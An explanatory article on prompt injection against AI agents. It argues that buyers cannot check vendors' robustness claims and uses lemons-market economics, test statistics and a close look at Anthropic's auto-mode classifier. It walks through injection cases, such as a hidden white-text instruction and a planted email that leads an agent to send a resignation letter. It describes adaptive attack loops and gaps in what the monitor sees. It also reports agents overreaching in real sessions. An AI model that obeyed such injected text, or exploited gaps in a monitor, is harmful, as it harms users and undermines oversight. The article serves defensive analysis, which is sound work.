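# Information asymmetry in vendor claims about AI agents' robustness to prompt injection

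## Prompt injection and why buyers cannot judge a seller's security claims

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction into material that the software was only meant to read, and the software carries out the instruction. The attack does the most harm through AI agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as browsing, sending email or running code. Companies that sell agents publish figures on how well their products resist prompt injection, but buyers can rarely check the figures. Economists use the term information asymmetry when one side of a sale knows more about the product's quality than the other, though it is unclear whether the sellers of agents do know more.

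### How an instruction gets in

An agent works in a loop. The user asks for something, the model writes a tool call (a structured command such as "open the newest message"), the surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues until it has a final answer. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test bed for defences, treats the agent as trusted and whatever the tools return as untrusted. Anyone may have written a hotel review or email that a tool returns, and the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an attacker did.

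Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise an email from a colleague. The colleague writes that Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock, then adds below, in white text on a white background, an instruction for any AI system to end its summary with a pancake recipe. The assistant gives the user both the new time and the recipe. The recipe is harmless, but the sender has decided part of what the assistant did without having access to it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in a page, file or message that the user asked the agent to handle.

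The cause lies in how language models take in text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by putting the visitor's input into a slot whose contents the database engine never executes. A language model has no such slot. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach it as one run of tokens (words and fragments of words), and it predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or run a detector over it. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology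 that doesn't have one, and advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

OpenAI, a large seller of AI agents, also wrote about its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports the security researcher Ariel Fogel's point that an injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions when an agent has tools. Email assistants routinely meet all three conditions in a rule of thumb Fogel cited from the developer Simon Willison: the danger is greatest when an agent can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI demonstration in which an automated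 attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email while going through the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

### What a test can show

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an injected instruction achieves the attacker's aim. If testers plant an instruction in 200 scenarios and the agent carries it out in 6, the rate is 3%. Whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

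The attack success rate also depends on what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave open. Some specify the action and all its details, some specify the action but leave the details to be read from a document, and some tell the agent to do whatever the document says. Attacks succeeded far more often on the last kind. A seller who tests mainly on precise requests will therefore publish a lower rate than customers should expect, and may do so in good faith.

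Test results also depend on the choice of attacks. A fixed test set is a list of attacks written in advance and run unchanged against every product. It takes little effort to run, anyone can repeat it, and it allows comparison between products. But a defence can do well on it by detecting surface features of those particular strings. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises to suit the defence. *AutoDojo* automates this process, starting with known injections and ranking them by how many user requests each one hijacks. A second language model uses the ranking to infer the likely type of defence and writes a new injection. The program tries the new injection on the agent, adds the score to the ranking and repeats the process for a small number of rounds. The attacker needs no access to the agent's internals and learns only whether an injection worked.

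Ma and colleagues studied ten defences and five models and found that fixed test sets often overstate protection by a wide margin, although some defences that restrict what the agent may do remained effective. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that defences with low attack success rates on a fixed set had rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attack.

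So adaptive tests are better, but they still can't prove an agent safe, because attackers act after the seller has built, tested and shipped the defence. An attacker can often get hold of the same product and try wordings in private until one works. The seller's tests cover only attacks that somebody had thought of, or some program had found, by the release date.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the general argument that one breach can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it will always avoid a bad outcome, because that claim covers the future with no end date. Herley mentions using a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither establishes that the password is safe nor refutes somebody who calls it unsafe. A tester can observe whether a system meets a stated goal, such as withstanding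 a particular list of 500 attacks, but meeting that goal doesn't establish that the system is safe, because an attack that isn't on the list may succeed.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson illustrates the attacker's advantage with a large program that has a million bugs, each of which a tester would hit on average once in a billion hours. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year testing finds about one bug. A defender who spends 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that the defender has already found the attacker's bug is 1 in 100. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what his inputs give, which understates the attacker's advantage.) These figures don't carry over to prompt injections, which can't be counted like bugs because an attacker can reword one endlessly, but the attacker still has the advantage.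 One remedy Anderson considers is to make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. David C similarly advises putting hard limits, outside the model, on what an agent can do after it has read a stranger's text.

Even a failed adaptive attack proves less than it seems to, because the attack may have been poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injection, reports a test with an adaptive attacker that never got enough feedback to improve. The paper does not count the failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks, but a seller with a product to launch has less reason to be this careful.

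### Akerlof's market for lemons

The standard account of a market in which buyers can't see quality comes from the economist George Akerlof, and the usual example is used cars. Anderson and Moore illustrate it with round numbers in *Information Security Economics*. A town has 100 used cars for sale, of which fifty are good and worth 2,000 dollars each, and fifty are lemons (American slang for bad cars) worth 1,000. The sellers know which is which, but the buyers don't, so buyers offer the average value of 1,500. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, and only lemons remain on sale. Once buyers realize this, the price falls to about 1,000.

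The collapse also requires that owners of good cars refuse 1,500. If good cars make up a share q of those for sale, buyers will pay 1,000 + 1,000q. An owner who would sell a good car for 1,400 stays in the market when q is one half and leaves when q drops below 0.4. So bad products drive out good ones when bad ones are common or good ones are expensive to supply.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, works out a more extreme case. Quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should change hands. But at a price p, owners offer only the cars with x below p. The average quality of those cars is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. No price works, so no cars are sold.

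The same problem can arise with two email agents instead of cars. Company A has spent heavily on limiting what its agent can do once it has read outside text. After expected losses from hijacking, A's agent is worth 2,000 a year to a customer, and B's, which lacks this protection, is worth 1,000. Both companies advertise a low attack success rate, each measured on attacks it chose itself. The customer can't tell the agents apart and offers 1,500 for either. If A's agent costs 1,700 a year to supply, A loses 200 on every sale. A could leave the market, but it is easier to stop paying for the security work. Unlike the owner of a used car, a software company chooses the quality of what it sells, so this market can fill with weak products even if no seller leaves.

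Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, makes a similar argument about agents that hire other agents from public directories. The hiring agent can see the advertised skill but not how reliable the provider actually is, and a provider that pays to be reliable earns no more than one that only claims to be. The paper is theoretical and contains no new measurements. Mittal adds that, unlike a used-car seller, a provider can swap the model behind an unchanged listing, so a test result that was accurate in March may not apply to the product offered in June.

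### Do the sellers know?

Anderson's 2001 paper applied Akerlof's model to security products to explain why bad products tend to drive out good ones even where competition is fairly strong. He thought the incentives of buyers and evaluators made matters worse. Managers often buy a product they know to be second-rate from a big-name supplier because nobody gets fired for doing so. Under schemes such as the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, the vendor pays the laboratory that evaluates its product.

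Sellers of agents have information that their customers lack. OpenAI, writing about Atlas, lists among its advantages over outside attackers its access to the inner workings of its models, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power. Customers have none of these. A seller also knows how many tests it ran and which results it left out. If this gap in information is the problem, forcing sellers to disclose what they know should help, because customers would pay 2,000 for A's agent and 1,000 for B's, and A would recover what it spent on security. Forced disclosure follows naturally from the model Anderson borrows, though he doesn't propose it in the paper.

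Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objects that the argument skips a step. That the buyer is ignorant doesn't mean that the seller is informed. Grigg sorts markets by who knows the quality of the goods:

| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Efficient market | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks best) | Silver bullets (security) |

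His example is a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it switches on and beeps but can't easily tell whether it reduces burglary, and the manufacturer is hardly better placed to find out. Testing it by pretending to be a burglar doesn't work, because the pretender lacks a burglar's knowledge. A real burglar hired to test it may be incompetent, atypical or dishonest about what he found, and the next burglar will look for gaps he missed.

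Grigg argues that if nobody knows what works, buyers will choose products for other reasons, mainly to avoid blame. A company that suffers a breach can point to standard practice if it used the same products as everyone else, but not if it tried something different. Buyers therefore herd towards a common set of products, which is slow to change even when better ones come along.

If sellers hold no good information, a law that makes them publish will produce numbers that mean little, and the market may settle on whichever test everybody accepts. New ways of measuring security have to come first. Grigg calls for research into security metrics, but he doesn't oppose all disclosure. He praises a California law that forces companies to tell people when their personal data has been lost, and he favours paying outsiders who find flaws, because both produce information that nobody had before. Anderson's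 and Grigg's views therefore agree on reporting actual breaches but differ on test scores, which are worth publishing only if they measure something.

Grigg says himself that his case rests on anecdote, and he knew of no study that had tested whether sellers were informed. Anderson and Moore, who take the other side, partly agree with him in their later survey. They allow that security is sometimes worse than a lemons market, because "even the vendor does not know how secure its software is". Vendors can be similarly uninformed about prompt injection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research on red teams, the testers who attack a product on its owner's behalf. The research found that many successful attacks may be one attack repeated with small variations, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A company in that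 position would sincerely tell its customers that its product had improved.

Both accounts seem partly right about agents, but about different facts. A seller knows its test conditions, its unpublished results and the incidents that customers have reported to it, and it can disclose these to the buyer. Neither side knows how often next year's attackers will hijack the agent. That is easier to study for agents than for burglar alarms, since a tester can run automated attacks against a copy of the product thousands of times. These tests give a lower bound on how easy the agent is to hijack, a bound that Grigg's alarm maker couldn't get for its alarms.

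### Signals, warranties, reputation and moral hazard

One of economists' standard remedies for hidden quality is a signal, something that is practical for a good seller to provide but too difficult for a bad one. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea to explain why employers pay more to workers with degrees. Employers can infer ability from a degree only if earning it takes capable students less effort than it takes others. A low attack success rate on a test the seller designed fails this condition, because the seller of a weak product can get the same result with as little effort by choosing easy attacks.

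A warranty can signal that an agent is robust because it costs more to offer on a weak one. As the online reference work Econlib explains, the sellers willing to offer a warranty are those confident that their car isn't a lemon. Suppose a company promises 10,000 dollars to any customer whose agent is hijacked. If a robust agent is hijacked once in a hundred customer-years and a weak one once in ten, the promise costs the first seller an average of 100 dollars per customer per year and the second 1,000. Grigg's objection applies here too, since a seller that doesn't know how often its agent is hijacked can't tell which of these costs it would face.

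Reputation works through repeat business. Akerlof observed that a brand name lets customers retaliate for a product's failure by no longer buying. But they must first notice the failure, and they may see no sign that an agent has forwarded a document to a stranger.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Anderson and Moore suggest it explains why British banks, which could usually leave customers with the cost of disputed card payments, spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud. A company that sells agents is in a similar position if its customers pay for every hijacking. Warranties shift that loss to the seller but also create some moral hazard, since customers with a guarantee have less reason to hesitate before giving an agent access to their bank accounts.

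## Anthropic's report of zero successful attacks on Claude Code's auto mode

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a change to Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. By default, the agent had asked the user to approve each command and file change. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier (here, a language model) decides which actions to allow and which to block. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reported several tests in support of the change. In one, an outside firm made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded.

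### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March, and the company opened it to all users on 10 July. The feature was meant to deal with fatigue, because people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post of 25 March, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The main alternative was a setting that turns off every prompt and offers no protection.

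Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. A probe scans whatever the tools return, such as a web page or the output of a command, and attaches a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The classifier then examines the action the agent proposes. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip this step, but shell commands and web requests generally go through it. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If the quick answer is to block, it reasons at length before deciding. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

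The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that the tools returned. Anthropic removes these so that they can't lead the classifier to approve an action. If a file tells the agent to post the user's passwords to a web address "for validation", the classifier doesn't see the file, but it does see an upload of passwords that the user didn't ask for. A successful injection therefore has to get the agent to follow it despite any warning, and the resulting action has to look like something the user wanted.

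Anthropic uses the slower second stage to reduce interruptions, although it also lets more dangerous actions through. In March the company tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, usually by overreaching while trying to help. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of these and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, which Anthropic called "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

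### The Trajectory Labs test

None of those 52 cases tested resistance to outside attackers. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test this, and the firm ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, so it could not have trained its models on them. An attack counted as a success if it led the agent to take an irreversible action that would have harmed a real user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

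The firm ran the same scenarios on Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent, and tested each product both with its automatic reviewer and with approvals switched off. The attack success rates were:

| Product and models | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% | 0.09% (average) |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Codex figures correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. The 0.09% figure fits two successes in 2,160 attempts, which suggests each of the three Claude models was tested against all 720. It can't come from 720 attempts alone, since a single success would be 0.14%.

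The comparison was careful in some ways. Both products browsed the web through identical tools built by Trajectory Labs, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at maximum reasoning while the Claude models ran at "high". In a footnote, Anthropic gave the versions (Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public ones on 17 July) and disclosed that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before the announcement, which "could change the results". OpenAI had therefore already replaced the product behind the 5.83% figure when customers first read it. The zero result also went out of date. By the time auto mode became the starting mode on every plan, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

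It is harder to judge whether the attacks were equally hard on both products. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and the test measures that quantity accurately. They ask testers to specify, among other things, whether attacks are direct, meaning developed on the target itself, or transferred from another model. Here the attacks had all been tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. This could have hurt Anthropic's results if its new models share weaknesses with Opus 4.7, or helped them if Anthropic had trained the new models to resist the kinds of attacks that fooled it. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

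Nobody tuned these attacks against auto mode. The products in the table faced a fixed set of attacks, and Ma and colleagues found that this kind of test often overstates protection.

### What zero in 720 supports

A result of zero limits how high the true success rate could plausibly be, though the rate may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − p)^720, which is 5% when p is about 0.42%. At any higher rate, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 0.42% is called the upper 95% confidence limit.

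A shortcut for this calculation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications. Some researchers who test agents report such limits. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, the best defence allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper gives an upper limit of 1.58% alongside the zero. Its formula gives slightly higher limits than the shortcut. Anthropic reported no limit, but the same formula would give about 0.5% for 720 attempts.

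Even 0.4% is too low if the attempts weren't independent, and they probably weren't, because Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. An injection that fails on the first run will probably fail on the next nine too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), Anthropic's guide to the statistics of model testing, warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. When answers within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the margin of error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage.

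The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from survey sampling. Here n is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Dividing 720 by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that the test was really worth:

| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Design effect | Effective attempts | Upper 95% limit |
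|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 4.1% |

Which row applies matters to a customer, because in the first at most about one hostile page in 240 would hijack the agent, while in the last it could be one in 25. The zero result can't show which row is right, because estimating ρ requires some variation in outcomes and every attack failed. Pooling the three Claude models doesn't help much, since all of them faced the same 72 scenarios. The Codex results could give some idea of the correlation, which would be high if the 42 successful attacks came from five scenarios and low if they came from forty. But Anthropic published only overall rates and a split between text and browser tasks, without counts for each scenario.

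The same uncertainty affects the comparison between the two companies. The 42 successful attacks on Codex must have come from at least five scenarios, since each ran only ten times. If there were exactly five, Codex failed in five scenarios where Claude Code failed in none, and two equally robust products would show a split that lopsided about one time in sixteen. If the successes were spread over many scenarios, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. So the evidence that Codex did worse on these attacks is somewhere between suggestive and very strong.

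All these limits assume that the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that customers will meet. But attackers look for whatever the product handles badly, whereas surgical patients don't choose their complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study finds no adverse effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The test gives no upper limit on the success rate of attacks unlike those that Trajectory Labs tried.

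### How much auto mode added

The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. The same attacks succeeded only twice in 2,160 attempts with no reviewer running, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Even if auto mode had no effect, two successes in the combined 4,320 attempts would both fall in the half without it one time in four. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, which had more attacks to stop. With it running, successes fell from 137 to 42, or about 69%.

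The zero is therefore mostly due to the models. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it advises readers to treat the results as "a measurement of the underlying model", but the reason it gives is that the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Elsewhere in the announcement, it presents the comparison with the unguarded model as a way "to illustrate the power of this defense-in-depth approach", which the data can't do. To measure what auto mode adds, the testers would have needed attacks that often succeeded against the unguarded model.

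Other tests in the announcement do measure the classifier, by presenting it with actions that are already dangerous, and its record there is worse. In one test, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands (937 of 1,053). In another, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that got through, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks it had held back. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

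That 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had seen and worked on, so the rate for unseen attacks alone may be higher. Anthropic, however, cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. This is fair for accidents, but less reassuring about deliberate attackers. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot to develop a method for testing such monitors, and gives no miss rates.

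A classifier that misses about a tenth of dangerous actions is compatible with a test that found no successful injections, because the classifier acts only after an injection has fooled the model. If an injection fools the model 0.09% of the time and the classifier misses 11% of the resulting actions, about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and a test of 2,160 attempts would find no successes about four times in five. But this calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. An attacker who can make a harmful step look like an ordinary part of the job may get past both the model and the classifier.

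### Human review as the comparison

Anthropic's answer to the misses is that customers should compare auto mode with what people actually do at a permission prompt, and it has good evidence that they do badly. Through a research vendor it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 times, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The counts that Anthropic gives are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

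| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode made 937 catches, and a tester working alongside it would have added only six. On these figures, a customer who turns auto mode off and goes back to clicking through prompts has much less protection against dangerous commands.

The testers may have been less careful than real users, though, because they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed their test environment. Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which is more telling because it suggests that they do read some things. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems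 had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

It is also sensible to compare auto mode with a careful user, not just the average one. In March Anthropic wrote that for somebody who manually approves every action with care, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and that it shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August it summarized its evidence by saying that "on every measure we tested, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review". But the published Trajectory Labs results don't include manual review. The firm compared auto mode with having no approvals at all, so it is unknown how often a person reviewing the actions would have stopped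 those injections.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) accepted the argument about fatigue but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands got through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the injection result. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run a malicious package that looks helpful. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

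Anthropic ended its announcement by cautioning that auto mode "relies on classification systems and therefore does not eliminate risk". The company still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production systems.

### A later attack and the reply attributed to Anthropic

About three weeks after the announcement, The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had tested three variants of an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, five times each. Each variant got the attacker's code to run in three or four of its five trials. Opus 5 was one of the models with no failures in the Trajectory Labs test. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often one collection of attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for an attack that would work on this product. He called his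 rates representative of "a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Fifteen trials are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they show that the upper limits calculated from the 720 attempts don't apply to every attack.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic. By his account, the company told him that the behaviour was working as designed and that auto mode was, in his paraphrase, "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic had made no public statement about the finding when The Next Web published its article on 1 September.

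If the paraphrase is accurate, it is consistent with the caveats of March and August, and Anthropic can fairly say that it never promised more. But the announcement's emphasis was very different. It gave prompt injection its own heading and opened that section by stating that no attack had succeeded against any of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's staff went further. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic telling a conference audience in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". He also quotes her colleague Thariq Shihipar writing that they should have called the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for the three conditions in his rule of thumb about dangerous agents.

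A customer who had read only the result of zero successful attacks would have a higher opinion of auto mode's security than Anthropic seems to have expressed to Rehberger, however the law on misleading claims would treat that difference. A guarantee would also have made the result a signal in the economists' sense. There was no guarantee, and Rehberger advises customers to run coding agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the operating system limits what the agent can touch and which addresses it can reach.

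On 22 October Anthropic added a note at the top of the announcement saying that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. In auto mode, according to the note, "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked".

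## Attack rates published by model developers and by outside testers

A customer choosing an agent needs the same measurement for every product, but Anthropic's test of auto mode covered only two products. System cards and outside tests cover more. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model to report its abilities, tests and risks, and the card may include results on prompt injection. Outside testers run their own attacks on many models and publish rankings.

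### What the developers report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave separate attack success rates for different kinds of work, and VentureBeat reported the highest and lowest. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A salesperson could truthfully quote any of these figures for the same model.

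The table shows results from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5. They cover four Anthropic models, all tested without safeguards and with "extended thinking", meaning that the models reason at length before acting. The first column uses attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company, and counts success within 15 attempts. The other columns count single attempts.

| Model | Gray Swan's attacks (within 15 attempts) | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
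|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the four models against Gray Swan's attacks but the strongest in a browser. Mythos 5 is close to Opus 5 on three of the tests, but browser attacks succeeded against it eight times as often. Anthropic does not explain these differences. A buyer who chose a browsing agent from the first column alone would pick the wrong model, even though one company ran all four tests and published the results side by side.

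Attack success rates also depend on the model's settings. Turning off extended thinking raised the rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in a browser. Which model ranks as more robust can also depend on whether the tester counts successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. In the coding test, with safeguards that scan incoming text, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 0.18% against Opus 5, but the attacker succeeded at least once in five of the 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5 and in four against Opus 5.

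OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI built. For Gray Swan's attacks, the card instead gives the attack success rate within 15 attempts.

Google and Meta had published less when VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures in June 2026. Google described its Gemini 3 models as more resistant to injection but gave no rate. Meta had tested a set of filters on a public benchmark of 97 tasks, where they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. A customer who deploys a Meta model without those filters learns little from this result.

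### Converting between one attempt and fifteen

A reader might try to convert OpenAI's 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to compare it with Anthropic's rates for 15 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that resists 96.23% of them withstands all 15 with probability 0.9623^15, or about 56%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 44% of the time. Under that assumption, 96% resistance per attempt and a 44% break rate over 15 attempts are the same result, but a buyer would react to them very differently.

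The Opus 4.6 figures show that the conversion doesn't work, because an attack's success depends heavily on the scenario. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 17.8% per attempt would pass 78.6% after eight attempts and be close to 100% after 200, but the reported rate after 200 was 78.6%. Anthropic's computer-use test had 14 scenarios in the July card, and 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. So it appears that attacks never succeeded in three scenarios, despite 200 attempts at each, and succeeded about 23% of the time on average in the other eleven.

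Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, according to Anthropic. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be 38%. The measured rates could arise if, for example, each attempt had roughly a 14% chance of success in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest.

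The error from assuming that attempts are independent also grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would imply 38% for ten, which is close to the reported rate, but 99% for a hundred.

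When scenarios differ in difficulty and every attempt comes from the same pool of attacks, converting a single-attempt rate into a rate for several attempts can only overstate the true rate. The result is therefore a ceiling, which can help check whether two tests were equally hard. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.79% on OpenAI's own test, a failure rate of 0.21%, gives a ceiling of about 3.1% for 15 attempts. OpenAI reports 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks. Dependence between attempts can't explain a rate above the ceiling, so Gray Swan's test must have been harder for Astra than OpenAI's.

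Even if every rate were on one scale, buyers would need to decide which number of attempts applies to them. An attacker targeting one company can send it many emails, so the rate for many attempts is the relevant one. Somebody who plants an instruction on a public web page gets one attempt at each agent that reads it. If a million agents with a 0.2% failure rate read the page, the expected number of hijackings is 2,000. The actual number could be far higher or close to zero, because the same text will tend to work on most copies of an agent or on none. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and risk detection each time they try, so its tests with 200 attempts per scenario give the attacker more help than most would have.

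### GPT-Red, OpenAI's private attacker

The attacker behind the 99.79% is GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models learn together (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. GPT-Red earns a reward when its injection works, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could learn to resist injections by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

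OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a contest that Gray Swan had run for human attackers. Against the older model GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

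OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and continued the approach with Astra. The training seems to have helped against other attacks too, since Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI measures GPT-Red's success in scenarios kept out of training, so Astra can't have memorized the answers. But Astra was still trained against GPT-Red, so the 99.79% is probably higher than it would be against an equally strong attacker that wasn't used in training.

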